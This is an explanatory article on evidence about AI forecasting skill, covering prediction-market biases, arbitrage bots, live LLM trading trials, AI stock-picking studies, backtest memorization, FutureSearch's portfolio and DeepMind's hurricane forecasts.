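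Confidence can also look like skill in a short record. Suppose the market gives the most likely decision a 92% chance before every meeting, and that this probability is correct. Someone who rounds it up to 100% beats the market by 0.0064 in Brier score each time that decision happens and does worse by 0.154 each time it doesn't, so one surprise cancels the gains from 24 successes. Over fourteen meetings there would be no surprise about 31% of the time, and the person rounding up would finish ahead of a perfect market. Luck of this kind could easily explain a result like September 2025, but it is a less likely explanation for all of the superforecasters' record, which covers more meetings and includes forecasts made well before each one, when the outcome was less certain.

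Good Judgment gives a better example from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures traders swung towards betting that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company argues that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist an overreaction like this. That is a fair criticism of the system in the Financial Times test, but it applies much less to a system like Bridgewater's, which can forecast without seeing prices and whose forecasts often differ from them by 20 points or more.

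## Automated traders in small and fast prediction markets

A program can make money on a prediction market without forecasting better than the market price. It can exploit a known bias, buy from someone whose offer is out of date, or trade on prices that are inconsistent with one another. Small markets and fast-moving ones should offer the most such chances, and one developer reports a very large profit there. But in the largest live trial described below, all six language models lost money.

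### Long shots cost too much

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts, from the exchange's launch in 2021 to April 2025. Most were small. Traders on both sides had put a total of $8,982 into the median contract, and the median trade was $35. The study left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading.

Long shots (contracts on unlikely outcomes) were overpriced throughout the last ten days before the market closed. People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average. Such losses come from pricing errors of only a few cents. If a contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% on average, while people who pay 95 cents for "No" gain just 2.1%.

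This bias was only slightly weaker in heavily traded markets than in neglected ones. In the study's fitted lines, a closing price of 5 cents corresponded to a true chance of about 2.8% in the least traded fifth of contracts and 3.5% in the most traded fifth, which had nearly 200 times as much trading on average. The bias was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, possibly because traders had become more sophisticated.

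The evidence from Polymarket is less clear. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar invested, though the confidence interval includes zero. The loss was 6.3% when every contract counted equally. When every event counted equally, so that an election with forty candidates counted once instead of forty times, long shots gained 4.1%. Long shots did worst in events with many contracts. The bias was clear in politics and crypto but absent in sports. Purchases at 90 cents or more were profitable by all three methods, but earned only 0.83% of the money invested, before fees.

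Nobody corrects these prices partly because selling a long shot ties up a lot of money for a small gain. Maresca notes that Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which makes waiting less costly. But the cost of waiting can't explain a bias in a market's last ten days. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce that bias with a model in which traders disagree and their average belief is 9% of the way from the truth to 50%, so on average they treat a 3% chance as about 7%.

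### Makers, takers and fees

Every Kalshi trade has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, takers lost 31.5% on the average contract and makers lost 9.6%. These averages count every contract equally, so the large percentage losses on cheap contracts strongly affect them. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

A program could follow that rule without reading the questions. But the standard deviation of the return was 33%, so it would take about 640 independent bets for the expected gain to equal two standard errors.

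At the time, makers paid no fee and takers paid 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price. The fee was 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract (3.5% of the stake) and a third of a cent on a 5-cent contract (6.7%). Kalshi later began charging makers too, but How Gambling Works' *Kalshi’s Favorite Lie* explains that takers still pay most of the fee. Takers also pay the spread, the gap between the best prices for buying and selling. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), which examined 600 Polymarket order books, found that spreads were wider on long shots.

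Posting offers has its own risk, because the people who accept them may know more than the maker. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, measured this in 41.6 million Kalshi trades. Informed trading was more common in markets on a single name, such as one company, than in broad ones. Makers still earned twice as much per contract in the single-name markets, because traders bought too much "Yes" in markets that mostly ended in "No", and the makers' gains from these traders covered their losses to informed ones.

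An AI that posts offers has strong competitors. Davis-Diver's *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (2026) reports that Kalshi recruits quantitative trading firms and hedge funds as makers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) says that most participants trade against professionals.

### Contradictory prices and stale offers

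A "Yes" and a "No" contract on the same question together always pay $1. If "Yes" costs 47 cents and "No" costs 50, anyone who buys both makes 3 cents whatever happens. The prices of contracts on all the candidates in an election should likewise add up to $1.

Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such contradictions on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025, when the platform charged no trading fee. They found them in 7,051 of about 17,200 contracts and estimated that traders made $39.6 million from the contradictions. The most successful account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 per transaction. They describe the biggest accounts as "bot-like" because they traded so often.

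Some of that profit involved risk. The study treats purchases by one account within about an hour as a single trade. Someone who bought "Yes" at 40 cents and then, after the price moved, bought "No" at 50 made 10 cents, but could have lost money before the second purchase. The count of contradictions may also be too high, because it uses the last traded prices, which could be more than two hours old.

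None of this requires predicting the future. A language model could help by spotting logical links between markets, such as the fact that a team that wins by two goals must also win. Saguillo and colleagues had one compare 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election. It marked 1,576 as linked, but only 13 of those passed a further check by program and by hand. Traders made about $95,000 from those 13 pairs, a tiny part of the total.

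By early 2026, contradictions were rare in at least one busy category. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) searched 75 million snapshots of the offers in 3,042 basketball markets and found seven contradictions that a trader could have exploited. Because that study used live offers, a stricter test than using past trades, comparing the two results doesn't show how much the gaps shrank. The results are consistent with bots having closed most of the gaps.

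Profiting from news within seconds also depends mainly on speed. Polymarket runs markets on whether bitcoin will be above a set price at the end of a 15-minute window. *OpenMarket* (2026) matches these markets with trades on Binance, a much larger crypto exchange. When bitcoin jumps on Binance, any Polymarket offer posted before the jump is out of date, and the first program to accept it profits. The program needs a fast connection and a simple formula. How Gambling Works points out that a bookmaker can ban customers who keep doing this, but a trader who posts offers on Kalshi can't.

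Language models that search and reason before each trade are too slow to compete with automated traders. They could write a fast trading program, but its profits would be little evidence of how well the models forecast.

### Covering many small markets

Betting on hundreds of neglected markets requires forecasting skill. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes a person who spends several hours finding a mispriced market and several more working out the odds, but can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can repeat the process for hundreds of markets a week.

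An AI can profit without forecasting any one market exceptionally well, but its advantage has to exceed its trading costs. A taker who pays 50 cents, including one cent for the spread, plus a 1.75-cent fee needs a true chance of almost 52% to break even. That is nearly three points above the 49-cent price before the spread.

Small markets may be harder to beat than they look. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.2 billion trades, found that markets with wide spreads had lower forecast errors than those with narrow ones, and suggests that niche markets attract specialists and few casual bettors. That is plausible, but their Brier scores would also be lower if more of their outcomes were nearly certain. By contrast, a poll-based model beat the price in Kalshi's thinly traded markets on the 2024 House races.

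### Reading last quarter's earnings call

An AI can also win by reading sources that few traders read. For example, Kalshi runs markets on whether a company's executives will say a particular word on their next quarterly earnings call with investors. The public transcript of the previous call helps predict this because executives repeat themselves, but few traders read it because it is long and dull.

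*Forecasting Future Language* tested GPT-5.1 on 856 of these markets, covering 70 calls by 50 companies between April and December 2025. The model made its forecasts seven days before each call, and the material in its prompt varied.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with nothing to read | 0.264 |
| With recent news | 0.237 |
| With the previous transcript | 0.204 |
| With both | 0.199 |
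| With both and the market price | 0.167 |
| The same, told to start from the price and adjust it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% adjusted forecast | 0.139 |

The old transcript helped the model much more than the news did, so reading is clearly important. But the traders had apparently learned at least as much, because the model never beat the price on its own. Even when the model could see the price, its forecasts moved too far from it.

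The mixture's advantage of 0.001 is weak evidence. The formula for mixtures used earlier implies that the adjusted forecast differed from the price by about 12 points on average, so the mixture differed from it by three to four points. The standard error of the gain is at least 0.0009, and probably larger because several markets concern the same call.

A trader would have struggled to profit from it. At a price of 60 cents, the taker's fee is 1.7 cents, and crossing the spread costs another cent or more. That leaves little of a three- or four-cent improvement, even if the mixture is exactly right.

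The model did better when the market price indicated more uncertainty. The model and the market favored different outcomes in 70 cases. The model was closer to the outcome in 22 of the 38 cases where the price was between 50% and 70%, but in only 6 of the 32 cases at other prices. A bot could be restricted to trading in the 50% to 70% range, but 22 out of 38 could easily be due to chance.

### From $35 to $2 million

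Alexander's essay also includes a report from a founder of Preseen, a startup whose bots did well in the Metaculus contests. The founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him but gives no trading records, so readers can only judge whether the report is plausible.

The money grew about 57,000-fold. Suppose the AI buys contracts at price q whose true chance is p. Wealth grows fastest in the long run if it stakes a share (p − q)/(1 − q) of its money each time, a rule that J. L. Kelly published in 1956. The average growth per bet, in natural logarithms, is

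p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With a price of 0.05 and a true chance of 0.08, the AI stakes 3.2% of its money, and each bet raises the natural logarithm of its money by about 0.008 on average. Multiplying the money by 57,000 requires a total rise of 10.95, which would take about 1,360 successive bets, or between six and seven a day for seven months. Because each stake is small, the AI could place several bets at once and still gain almost as much per bet.

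| Price | True chance | Bets needed before fees | With the taker's fee described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 8% | 1,360 | 1,780 |
| 6 cents | 8% | 3,390 | 5,470 |
| 50 cents | 60% | 540 | 800 |

Paying one cent more for the same long shot more than doubles the number of bets needed. Long shots are also unlikely to be bargains, since they are usually overpriced. An AI with a ten-point advantage on even-money contracts would need far fewer bets. That large advantage corresponds to beating the market price by 0.01 in Brier score, and no model that Gu and colleagues tested beat it by that much. However, their results are averages over all of a model's forecasts, while a trader can choose its bets.

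Luck could shorten the series too. With 5-cent contracts, total growth over 1,360 bets has a standard deviation of about 5, almost half the total growth. A run that was lucky by one standard deviation would need only about 860 bets.

The AI can't always bet as much as the calculation assumes. With $2 million, a 3.2% stake is $63,000, seven times the total amount in the median contract that Bürgi and colleagues studied. Even a well-known market can have little on offer at the best price. Six days before the release of US inflation figures in May 2025, a buyer could get only $33.60 worth of one Kalshi contract at 32 cents and had to pay 33 cents for more.

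Suppose the AI can never stake more than $1,000 per market. It reaches that limit after about 840 bets, when it has about $32,000. From then on, each bet earns an expected $600 however much money the AI has, so it needs almost 3,300 more bets to reach $2 million. That works out to about 20 bets a day over the whole period, which a program covering hundreds of markets could manage. The real limit was probably higher, because prediction markets have grown greatly since early 2025. The report is therefore possible, but only if the AI had a substantial advantage in a large number of markets.

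Alexander asked whether the AI could do it again in another seven months. The founder said no, because there was "only so much easy money on Kalshi" and his AI had taken it. Other people with similar AIs had also begun to compete with him. Both reasons follow from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that cheap research reduces the pricing errors that make it profitable.

Any particular trader would be unlikely to multiply their money 57,000-fold by luck alone. If prices are exactly fair, no strategy has more than a one in 57,000 chance of doing so, since a higher chance would make it profitable on average. But if a tenth of Polymarket's 2.48 million accounts had bet everything in pursuit of such a gain, about four could have succeeded without any skill.

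Alexander met his founders around the annual prediction market conference, which people whose bots lost money have little reason to attend, so we don't hear from them. The Business Index's *A Handful of Gen Z Traders Are Winning Big on Kalshi* (2026) reports that more than 70% of all Kalshi traders lost money over six months. More than half of Polymarket accounts that bet on the 2026 midterms also lost money, according to an analysis reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. These figures don't measure how AI traders do as a group, but they suggest that a few winners' results are poor evidence of how everyone who tried did.

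### Trials with published results

Trials that announce their method and report every account avoid this problem. In *Prediction Arena*, six models each received $10,000 in real money to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, starting in January 2026. They could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in 29 fixed types of market.

| Model | Trades | Return on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% |
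| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% |

Trading costs probably explain part of the losses. According to the study, spreads were often between 2 and 5 cents. Buying a contract at 50 cents and selling it at 48, with a taker's fee of about 1.75 cents each way, costs 5.5 cents, or 11% of the stake, if the fair price doesn't change. The models often sold early, and only 19% to 32% of those positions made money. But trading costs can't explain all of the losses, because the model with the fewest trades lost the most.

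The same models lost only 1.1% on average in four weeks on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets. The smaller loss may reflect better choices or smaller bets. The average also includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which made no trades. Four newer models then traded with simulated money for three days, and their returns on Polymarket ranged from −10.1% to +6.0%. The simulation filled every order, which real markets don't do, and three days is too short to judge the models' skill.

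In one of two small trials that made money, Gu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 a budget of $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It checked the markets every two hours, skipped the types of market that language models were known to forecast badly, and placed 236 orders in 129 markets. It made a profit of about $160, or 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The researchers say they were not trying to establish a reliable trading advantage.

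*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) reports a profit of $53.92 from 20 predictions on a live Polymarket account. A more useful experiment in the paper replayed 58 earlier trades with the same forecasts but different betting rules. Staking $10 on every contract that looked underpriced lost 10.7%. Staking more when the apparent advantage was larger lost 55.5%, because the model was often most wrong when it disagreed most with the price. The full system dropped trades with stale data, low confidence or little liquidity, staked a quarter of the amount given by Kelly's rule on the rest, and gained 15.9%.

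That gain is not evidence of good forecasting, because the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time. The sample is also small, and the experiment compared five rules on it. But the experiment shows how much a trading result can depend on decisions unrelated to the forecast. Kelly's rule assumes that p is correct, so a model that is confidently wrong makes its largest bets in cases where it should not bet.

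### Insiders

No reader of public sources could have matched the well-timed bets on the 2026 strike on Iran, and there have been other cases like it. Nechepurenko cites an estimate by Mitts and Ofir that traders with apparent inside information made $143 million on Polymarket over two years. The trades they flagged won 69.9% of the time, partly because profitability was one of the signs they used to flag a trade. But traders also made suspicious bets before Google published its 2025 search rankings, before Taylor Swift announced her engagement and before OpenAI launched several products.

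Small markets are not safe from insider trading. Nechepurenko lists eight suspected cases, in markets ranging from $148,000 of trading to more than $2 billion, and the cases do not cluster in the largest markets. An AI should find the most carelessly set prices in neglected markets, but those may also be the markets where one employee knows the answer.

A small share of insiders can wipe out a trading bot's profit. Suppose public evidence supports a probability of 40%, and an AI that has read all of it offers "Yes" at 42 cents. It expects to make 2 cents from each ordinary buyer. An insider buys only when the event is going to happen, so the AI loses 58 cents on that sale. If one buyer in thirty is an insider, the AI only breaks even on average, even though its forecast was the best anyone could have made from public sources.

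## Company earnings and share prices

Shares in large companies trade far more heavily than Kalshi contracts, so an AI forecaster should find fewer errors in share prices. Professional analysts, who forecast companies' earnings (their profits) and share prices, are a second crowd to beat. One machine-learning system beat a little over half of analysts' price forecasts but lost to them on earnings. There is less evidence that AI can beat the share price itself. The most recent evidence comes from a nine-month live trial and a simulated portfolio that has run for a year. The portfolio's lead over the market more than halved between May and August 2026.

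### Slow reactions to earnings news

For decades, share prices adjusted to earnings reports more slowly than they would have if investors had read every report as soon as it came out. In 1989 Bernard and Thomas showed that shares of US companies with unexpectedly good earnings kept rising for weeks after the announcement, while those with unexpectedly bad earnings kept falling. An investor who bought the tenth of companies with the best surprises and sold short the tenth with the worst (borrowing the shares and selling them, to profit if they fell) would have gained about 4.2% over the next 60 trading days, before costs.

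One explanation for this drift is that many investors were not paying attention. DellaVigna and Pollet (2009) compared announcements made on Fridays, when investors may be thinking about the weekend, with those made on other days. The immediate price reaction was 15% weaker on Fridays and the delayed reaction 70% stronger. But companies choose when to announce, and Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found that companies that announce on Fridays get weak reactions on other days too. The Friday effect may therefore be due to the kind of company that announces on Fridays rather than to the day itself.

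Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009) measured distraction by the number of other companies reporting on the same day, which a single company has less control over. On busy days, prices reacted less at first and drifted more afterwards. Hong, Lim and Stein (2000) found that, among companies of similar size, price trends lasted longer for those that few analysts followed, especially after bad news.

These effects have shrunk. Martineau (2022) found that the drift after earnings surprises had disappeared by 2006 for all but the smallest US companies, and later for those as well. McLean and Pontiff (2016) found that the returns from 97 patterns academics had identified in share returns were 58% lower after publication. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (Chen and Pu, 2026) cites other work showing that daily profits from known patterns have essentially vanished since the early 2000s.

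A simple program can compare reported earnings with the forecast in a fraction of a second, so it makes sense that this opportunity disappeared first. Working out what a long document implies for a company's profits used to require a person, so a language model should have more of an advantage at that task.

### An AI analyst against human ones

*From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared human analysts' forecasts of share prices twelve months ahead, made from 2001 to 2018, with those of an "AI analyst" built for the study. The AI combined five machine-learning methods that predate today's language models. Each time a human analyst published a forecast, the AI made its own from public information available just beforehand, including company accounts, economic data and the text of company disclosures. It was not given any analysts' forecasts.

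The study, published in a journal in 2024, compared the AI's price forecasts with about 1.15 million human ones. Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* reports that the AI beat 54.5% of them. The researchers kept improving the model until they were confident it would beat people, so that figure isn't an independent test of whether machines do. The AI was almost exactly level with analysts who had performed well in each of the previous five years.

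The 54.5% also measures the AI against individual analysts, not their consensus, which is usually harder to beat. But a consensus still contains any error that most analysts share, and the study suggests they share some. Cao and colleagues used machine learning to predict and remove the bias in each analyst's forecast. In their 2022 draft, this raised the analysts' win rate against the AI from 44.2% to 48.2%, closing 69% of the gap to 50%. Most of the AI's advantage therefore came from avoiding predictable human errors.

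The AI did best when there was a lot of public information about a company. People did better with small companies whose shares traded little, companies in financial distress, fast-changing industries, and companies whose value lay mostly in intangible assets such as patents and brands.

An analyst who covers a small company studies it closely and may know its managers and customers. The AI had to rely on public documents, and small companies produce fewer of them. The result for small companies therefore may not contradict the idea that AI should win first where few people are looking. An AI could still beat the price of a neglected share, which most investors have not studied, while losing to the one analyst who has.

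Analysts also did much better at forecasting earnings, beating the AI 69.2% of the time. One reason may be that managers have some discretion over the earnings they report and can use it to meet analysts' forecasts, so a forecast can help bring about the result it predicts. Cao and colleagues chose share prices as their main test partly to avoid this problem.

Combining the AI with the analysts worked better than using either alone. An AI model that was also given the analysts' forecasts beat the AI-only forecast 54.8% of the time. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's, according to Morningstar. Avoiding extreme errors is probably the more useful gain, since an investor can lose more from one disastrous forecast than from many slightly inaccurate ones.

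### Correcting the consensus

Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2020) used machine learning to find out when the analysts' consensus is wrong. In *Man vs. Machine Learning*, they forecast company earnings up to two years ahead. Unlike the AI analyst, their system used analysts' forecasts as an input, along with company accounts and economic data (UNSW BusinessThink, *How to beat analysts and the stock market with machine learning*). The difference between the analysts' forecast and the machine's is an estimate of the analysts' bias.

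Analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so for earnings further in the future. Shares in the companies with the most inflated forecasts later earned lower returns, which suggests that investors had believed the analysts. Managers of those companies were also more likely to issue new shares, as one would expect if they realised their shares were overpriced.

Whether machines forecast earnings better than analysts depends heavily on the method. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that the simple linear models in common use were less accurate than analysts. *Expectations Matter* tested many machine-learning designs, and 80% of them failed to beat analysts. The most accurate design consistently did, by correcting analysts' predictable biases. A researcher who tries many designs and reports the best one can therefore overstate how well machines would have done for someone who had to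 choose a design in advance.

### Trading on headlines

Lopez-Lira and Tang tested whether a language model with no financial training could be used to profit from news. In a paper first released in 2023, they gave ChatGPT headlines about companies and asked whether each was good, bad or uncertain news for the share price. Their strategy was to buy shares in companies with good news and sell short shares in those with bad news. All the headlines were published after the model's training cutoff, so its training data could not have included what happened next.

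The model predicted the first price reaction very well, but traders could not profit from that because the price had usually moved before they could act. The profit came from the smaller drift that followed. The drift was easier to predict for small companies and after bad news, as the research on inattention would suggest.

Those trades are also the most expensive, because small companies' shares have wider spreads and short sellers have to pay to borrow shares. If each purchase and each sale costs 0.1%, a strategy that replaces all its holdings every day costs 0.2% of its capital a day, or about 50% over a year.

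The returns also fell quickly. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment divided by its volatility, dropped from about 6.5 in late 2021 to about 1.2 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang interpret this as a sign that more investors were using language models and prices were reflecting news faster. Grossman and Stiglitz's argument also implies that prices will reflect more information when research becomes cheap. But the fall took place over less than three years, and market conditions also changed a great deal in that time, so the timing alone can't prove that language models caused it.

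Mutual funds that used earlier machine-learning methods had little success against the market. Morningstar summarises a 2022 study by Chen and Ren in which the funds' performance was statistically indistinguishable from the market's in 25 of 26 months. They did better than funds run by people, largely because they traded less and so had lower costs.

### A live trial in 2025

Chen and Pu ran a more demanding test with a newer model. Starting in April 2025, they had a leading language model with web search rate about 1,000 of the largest US companies from −5 to 5 every trading day. The model chose what to read. They collected the ratings before the next day's trading, so neither the model's memory nor its search results could contain the outcome.

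They then calculated the return from a daily strategy of buying shares in the 20 highest-rated companies at the next morning's opening price and selling them a day later. By January 2026, this portfolio had gained about 50%, compared with 26% for an index of all the companies. After adjusting for the market's rise and five other common patterns in share returns, they estimated an alpha (the return that those patterns do not explain) of 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year.

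This is striking because investors watch large US companies most closely. The result is also uncertain, since the t-statistic of 2.46 implies a 95% interval from about 0.04% to 0.33% a day, or 9% to 83% a year. The advantage shrank rapidly when the portfolio included more companies, so the result depends partly on the choice of 20. The portfolio was also weighted by market value, so a few very large companies could account for much of the return.

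The adjustment doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. For example, it doesn't remove the effect of favouring a particular industry, so a model that favoured technology companies in a good year for them could appear skilled. Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would take less than 10% of the alpha, but if the portfolio changed completely every day and each trade cost 0.05%, costs would take more than half of the alpha.

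The AI showed no ability to pick losers, as the companies it rated lowest performed about as well as the market. Chen and Pu suggest that this is because good news is clear and consistent across the web, whereas companies disguise bad news and investors on social media argue that a falling share is a bargain. Lopez-Lira and Tang found the opposite, that returns were more predictable after bad news. Both results may be right, because bad news about a small company can take days to reach investors, while thousands of people trade on bad news about a very large company within minutes.

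### When a model remembers the prices

A nine-month record is short for a trading strategy, and fund managers would normally test one on decades of past prices. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains why this does not work for language models. A rule such as "buy companies worth less than ten times last year's earnings" contains no information about history, so a researcher can fairly test it on prices from 1995. But a language model's training data includes what happened after 1995, and the model cannot exclude that information from its forecasts.

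Even a slight memory of the test period can produce very high returns in a backtest. Suppose a model has no forecasting ability but remembers enough to guess correctly whether a share rose or fell on 55% of days instead of 50%. A share with a daily volatility of 2% moves by about 1.6% on a typical day. The model would gain (0.55 − 0.45) × 1.6%, or 0.16% a day, which is about 40% a year and close to the alpha in Chen and Pu's live trial. If it traded hundreds of shares, that return would look almost free of risk.

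*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that language models could recall the exact values of some economic and financial data from before their training cutoffs. Telling the models to ignore later information didn't prevent this, and removing company names was unreliable because the models could often identify the company from the remaining details. Even without recalling any prices, a model can benefit from later information in its training data. If that data shows that Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies, the model may interpret a 2021 report about Nvidia too favourably.

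Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff avoids most of this problem, but it leaves just a few months of data for the newest models. Older models can be tested over a longer period, but their results are less informative about the systems investors would use today. Search results can also reveal what happened, so FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages when it writes a forecasting question and later lets models search only those pages.

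FutureSearch also looks for signs that a model is remembering outcomes instead of predicting them. Before publishing a score for Claude Opus 5, it asked the model five hard-to-guess questions about events in May 2026, the last month of the model's training data, including who won the Kentucky Derby. The model answered none correctly. FutureSearch also found that the model's advantage was not largest on the questions closest to its training cutoff. These tests are useful, but a model that cannot name a winner may still have a general sense of which industries did well.

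Statistical models without this kind of memory can benefit from hindsight in other ways. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes an AI analyst that began with market data from 1980 to 1990 and then adjusted fund managers' portfolios over the following three decades. It beat 93% of the managers. They had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million per quarter, and the AI's adjustments added $17.1 million per quarter to that. But the researchers chose the model's 170 variables and its methods long after 1990. A fund manager at the time would not have known which choices would work, and competitors with the same tools would have reduced the profit.

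### FutureSearch's year against the market

On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch's AI agents forecast the revenue, profit margin and shareholder payouts of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as far ahead as 2035. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* puts the cost of analysing the whole index at $10,000 or more, or roughly $20 per company, and estimates that expert analysts would need at least 1,000 hours to do the same work.

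The company used these forecasts to estimate what each business was worth. It then built a paper portfolio that bought the most undervalued company in each industry and sold short the half that looked most overvalued, for a total of 51 purchases and 231 short sales. It sold the forecasts to the public that August, so it could not have changed them later without customers noticing.

| Since 5 August 2025 | To May 2026 | To 10 August 2026 |
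|---|---|---|
| Portfolio's return | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| S&P 500's return | 16.9% | 23.5% |
| Portfolio's Sharpe ratio | 3.1 | 1.45 |
| Portfolio's annual alpha | 21% | 10.9% |

Between May and August the portfolio gained less than 1% while the index gained almost 6%. By August the index's Sharpe ratio, at 1.51, was slightly higher than the portfolio's. FutureSearch's articles about its method still gave the May figures, while its results page gave the later ones.

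In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports that a founder of FutureSearch claims to be beating the stock market by 25% with a "market-neutral" portfolio. The 25% is probably the portfolio's total return. All of that return would count as an advantage if the portfolio were unaffected by the market, because the short sales provide the money for the purchases. But buying and shorting equal amounts does not guarantee that the market has no effect, and this portfolio had a beta of 0.51, meaning that it tended to rise by about half a percent when the index rose by one percent. In a year when the index gained 23.5%, much of the portfolio's return therefore came from the market.

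The alpha of 10.9% allows for this, so it is the better measure of skill, but it could easily be due to luck. With the market's influence removed, the portfolio's volatility was about 13% a year, so an alpha measured over one year has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The portfolio would have to perform this well for five or six years before its alpha was two standard errors above zero.

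Some of the alpha may also have come from a general preference for cheap shares. FutureSearch shorted Nvidia, which it valued at $2.3 trillion when the market value was $4.4 trillion, and bought Southwest Airlines, which it valued at more than twice the market price. A portfolio chosen this way tends to do well whenever cheap shares outperform popular ones, even if the forecasts behind it are poor. Chen and Pu adjusted for this pattern, but FutureSearch's alpha is adjusted only for the market. The results also leave out dividends, commissions and the cost of borrowing 231 companies' shares. A year of share prices is also weak evidence of whether forecasts of revenue in 2035 are accurate.

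Alexander found the claim more believable because the founder also reported beating Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. The published results show that by 11 August 2026, FutureSearch's simulated Kalshi portfolio had gained 49.8% in less than six months, but its simulated Polymarket portfolio had lost 19.6%. A real-money Kalshi account was up 5.9% after two months, before any of its bets had settled.

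Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, is more cautious about the stock record than Alexander's account suggests. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he says that the portfolio looks extremely good, but shows only that one of the company's methods was good ten months earlier. He also says that most money in finance comes from strategies other than better forecasting. Hedge funds may have stronger evidence than any that is public, but they have strong reason to hide it. Schwarz says "I don't think we'd find out about it" if one of them had learned to make money from forecasts like these.

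## Hurricanes and hospital admissions

A hurricane takes the same path whatever anyone forecasts, unlike a share price, which changes when investors learn to predict it. Developers can train AI systems on long records of weather and disease, check forecasts against outcomes within days or weeks, and compare their systems with official forecasts. In 2025, Google DeepMind's cyclone model predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center at most lead times, though it was no better overall at predicting their strength. The following winter, programs written by another Google system had the best average accuracy in forecasting US hospital admissions for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, a common respiratory virus. An earlier win on past COVID-19 data had come largely from leakage.

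### Simulated and learned weather

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It starts from the latest observations and uses the equations of motion to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this step until it reaches the end of the forecast. The whole calculation takes a supercomputer hours.

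A learned model uses a neural network instead of the equations. Its developers give it past states of the atmosphere and adjust it until it is good at predicting the state that followed, typically six hours later. To forecast five days ahead, the network runs twenty times, with each run after the first starting from the previous prediction. This is much faster than running a simulation.

DeepMind released its cyclone model in June 2025. According to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), the company trained it on global weather data and on records of tropical cyclones from the past 45 years. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract. The models contain no physics equations, but physics still influences what they learn, because meteorologists reconstruct the past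 weather used in training by fitting a physical model to old observations.

The cyclone records probably matter most for predicting wind speed. The European weather centre also ran a learned model in 2025. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that it predicted storm tracks better than the centre's physical model but had no skill in predicting intensity. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and global weather data tend to smooth them out, so a model that learns only from such data will underestimate strong storms.

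### How the official forecast is made

Every six hours, NHC forecasters predict a storm's position and maximum wind at eight lead times, from 12 hours to five days. They start with the output of many models, including physical simulations and statistical models based on how past storms behaved. They also use consensus forecasts, which combine several models. The simplest is an average. A more complex one, HCCA, gives more weight to models with better records and corrects each model's usual biases. If a model tends to put storms 20 miles too far north, for example, HCCA can move that model's track south.

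The forecasters then make their own forecast of the storm's track and intensity. They prefer to change it gradually, because officials can't easily plan an evacuation around a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours.

After testing learned models, NHC staff added them to this mix as guidance during the 2025 season, according to a National Weather Service interview with the NHC's Wallace Hogsett. The official forecast was therefore not fully independent of DeepMind's.

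### The 2025 season

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the official forecasts with the models on identical sets of cases. These are the average errors for the Atlantic, with track errors in nautical miles (1.85 km) and wind errors in knots:

| Hours ahead | Track, official | Track, DeepMind | Wind, official | Wind, DeepMind | Track forecasts compared |
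|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 193 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 170 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 135 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 103 |
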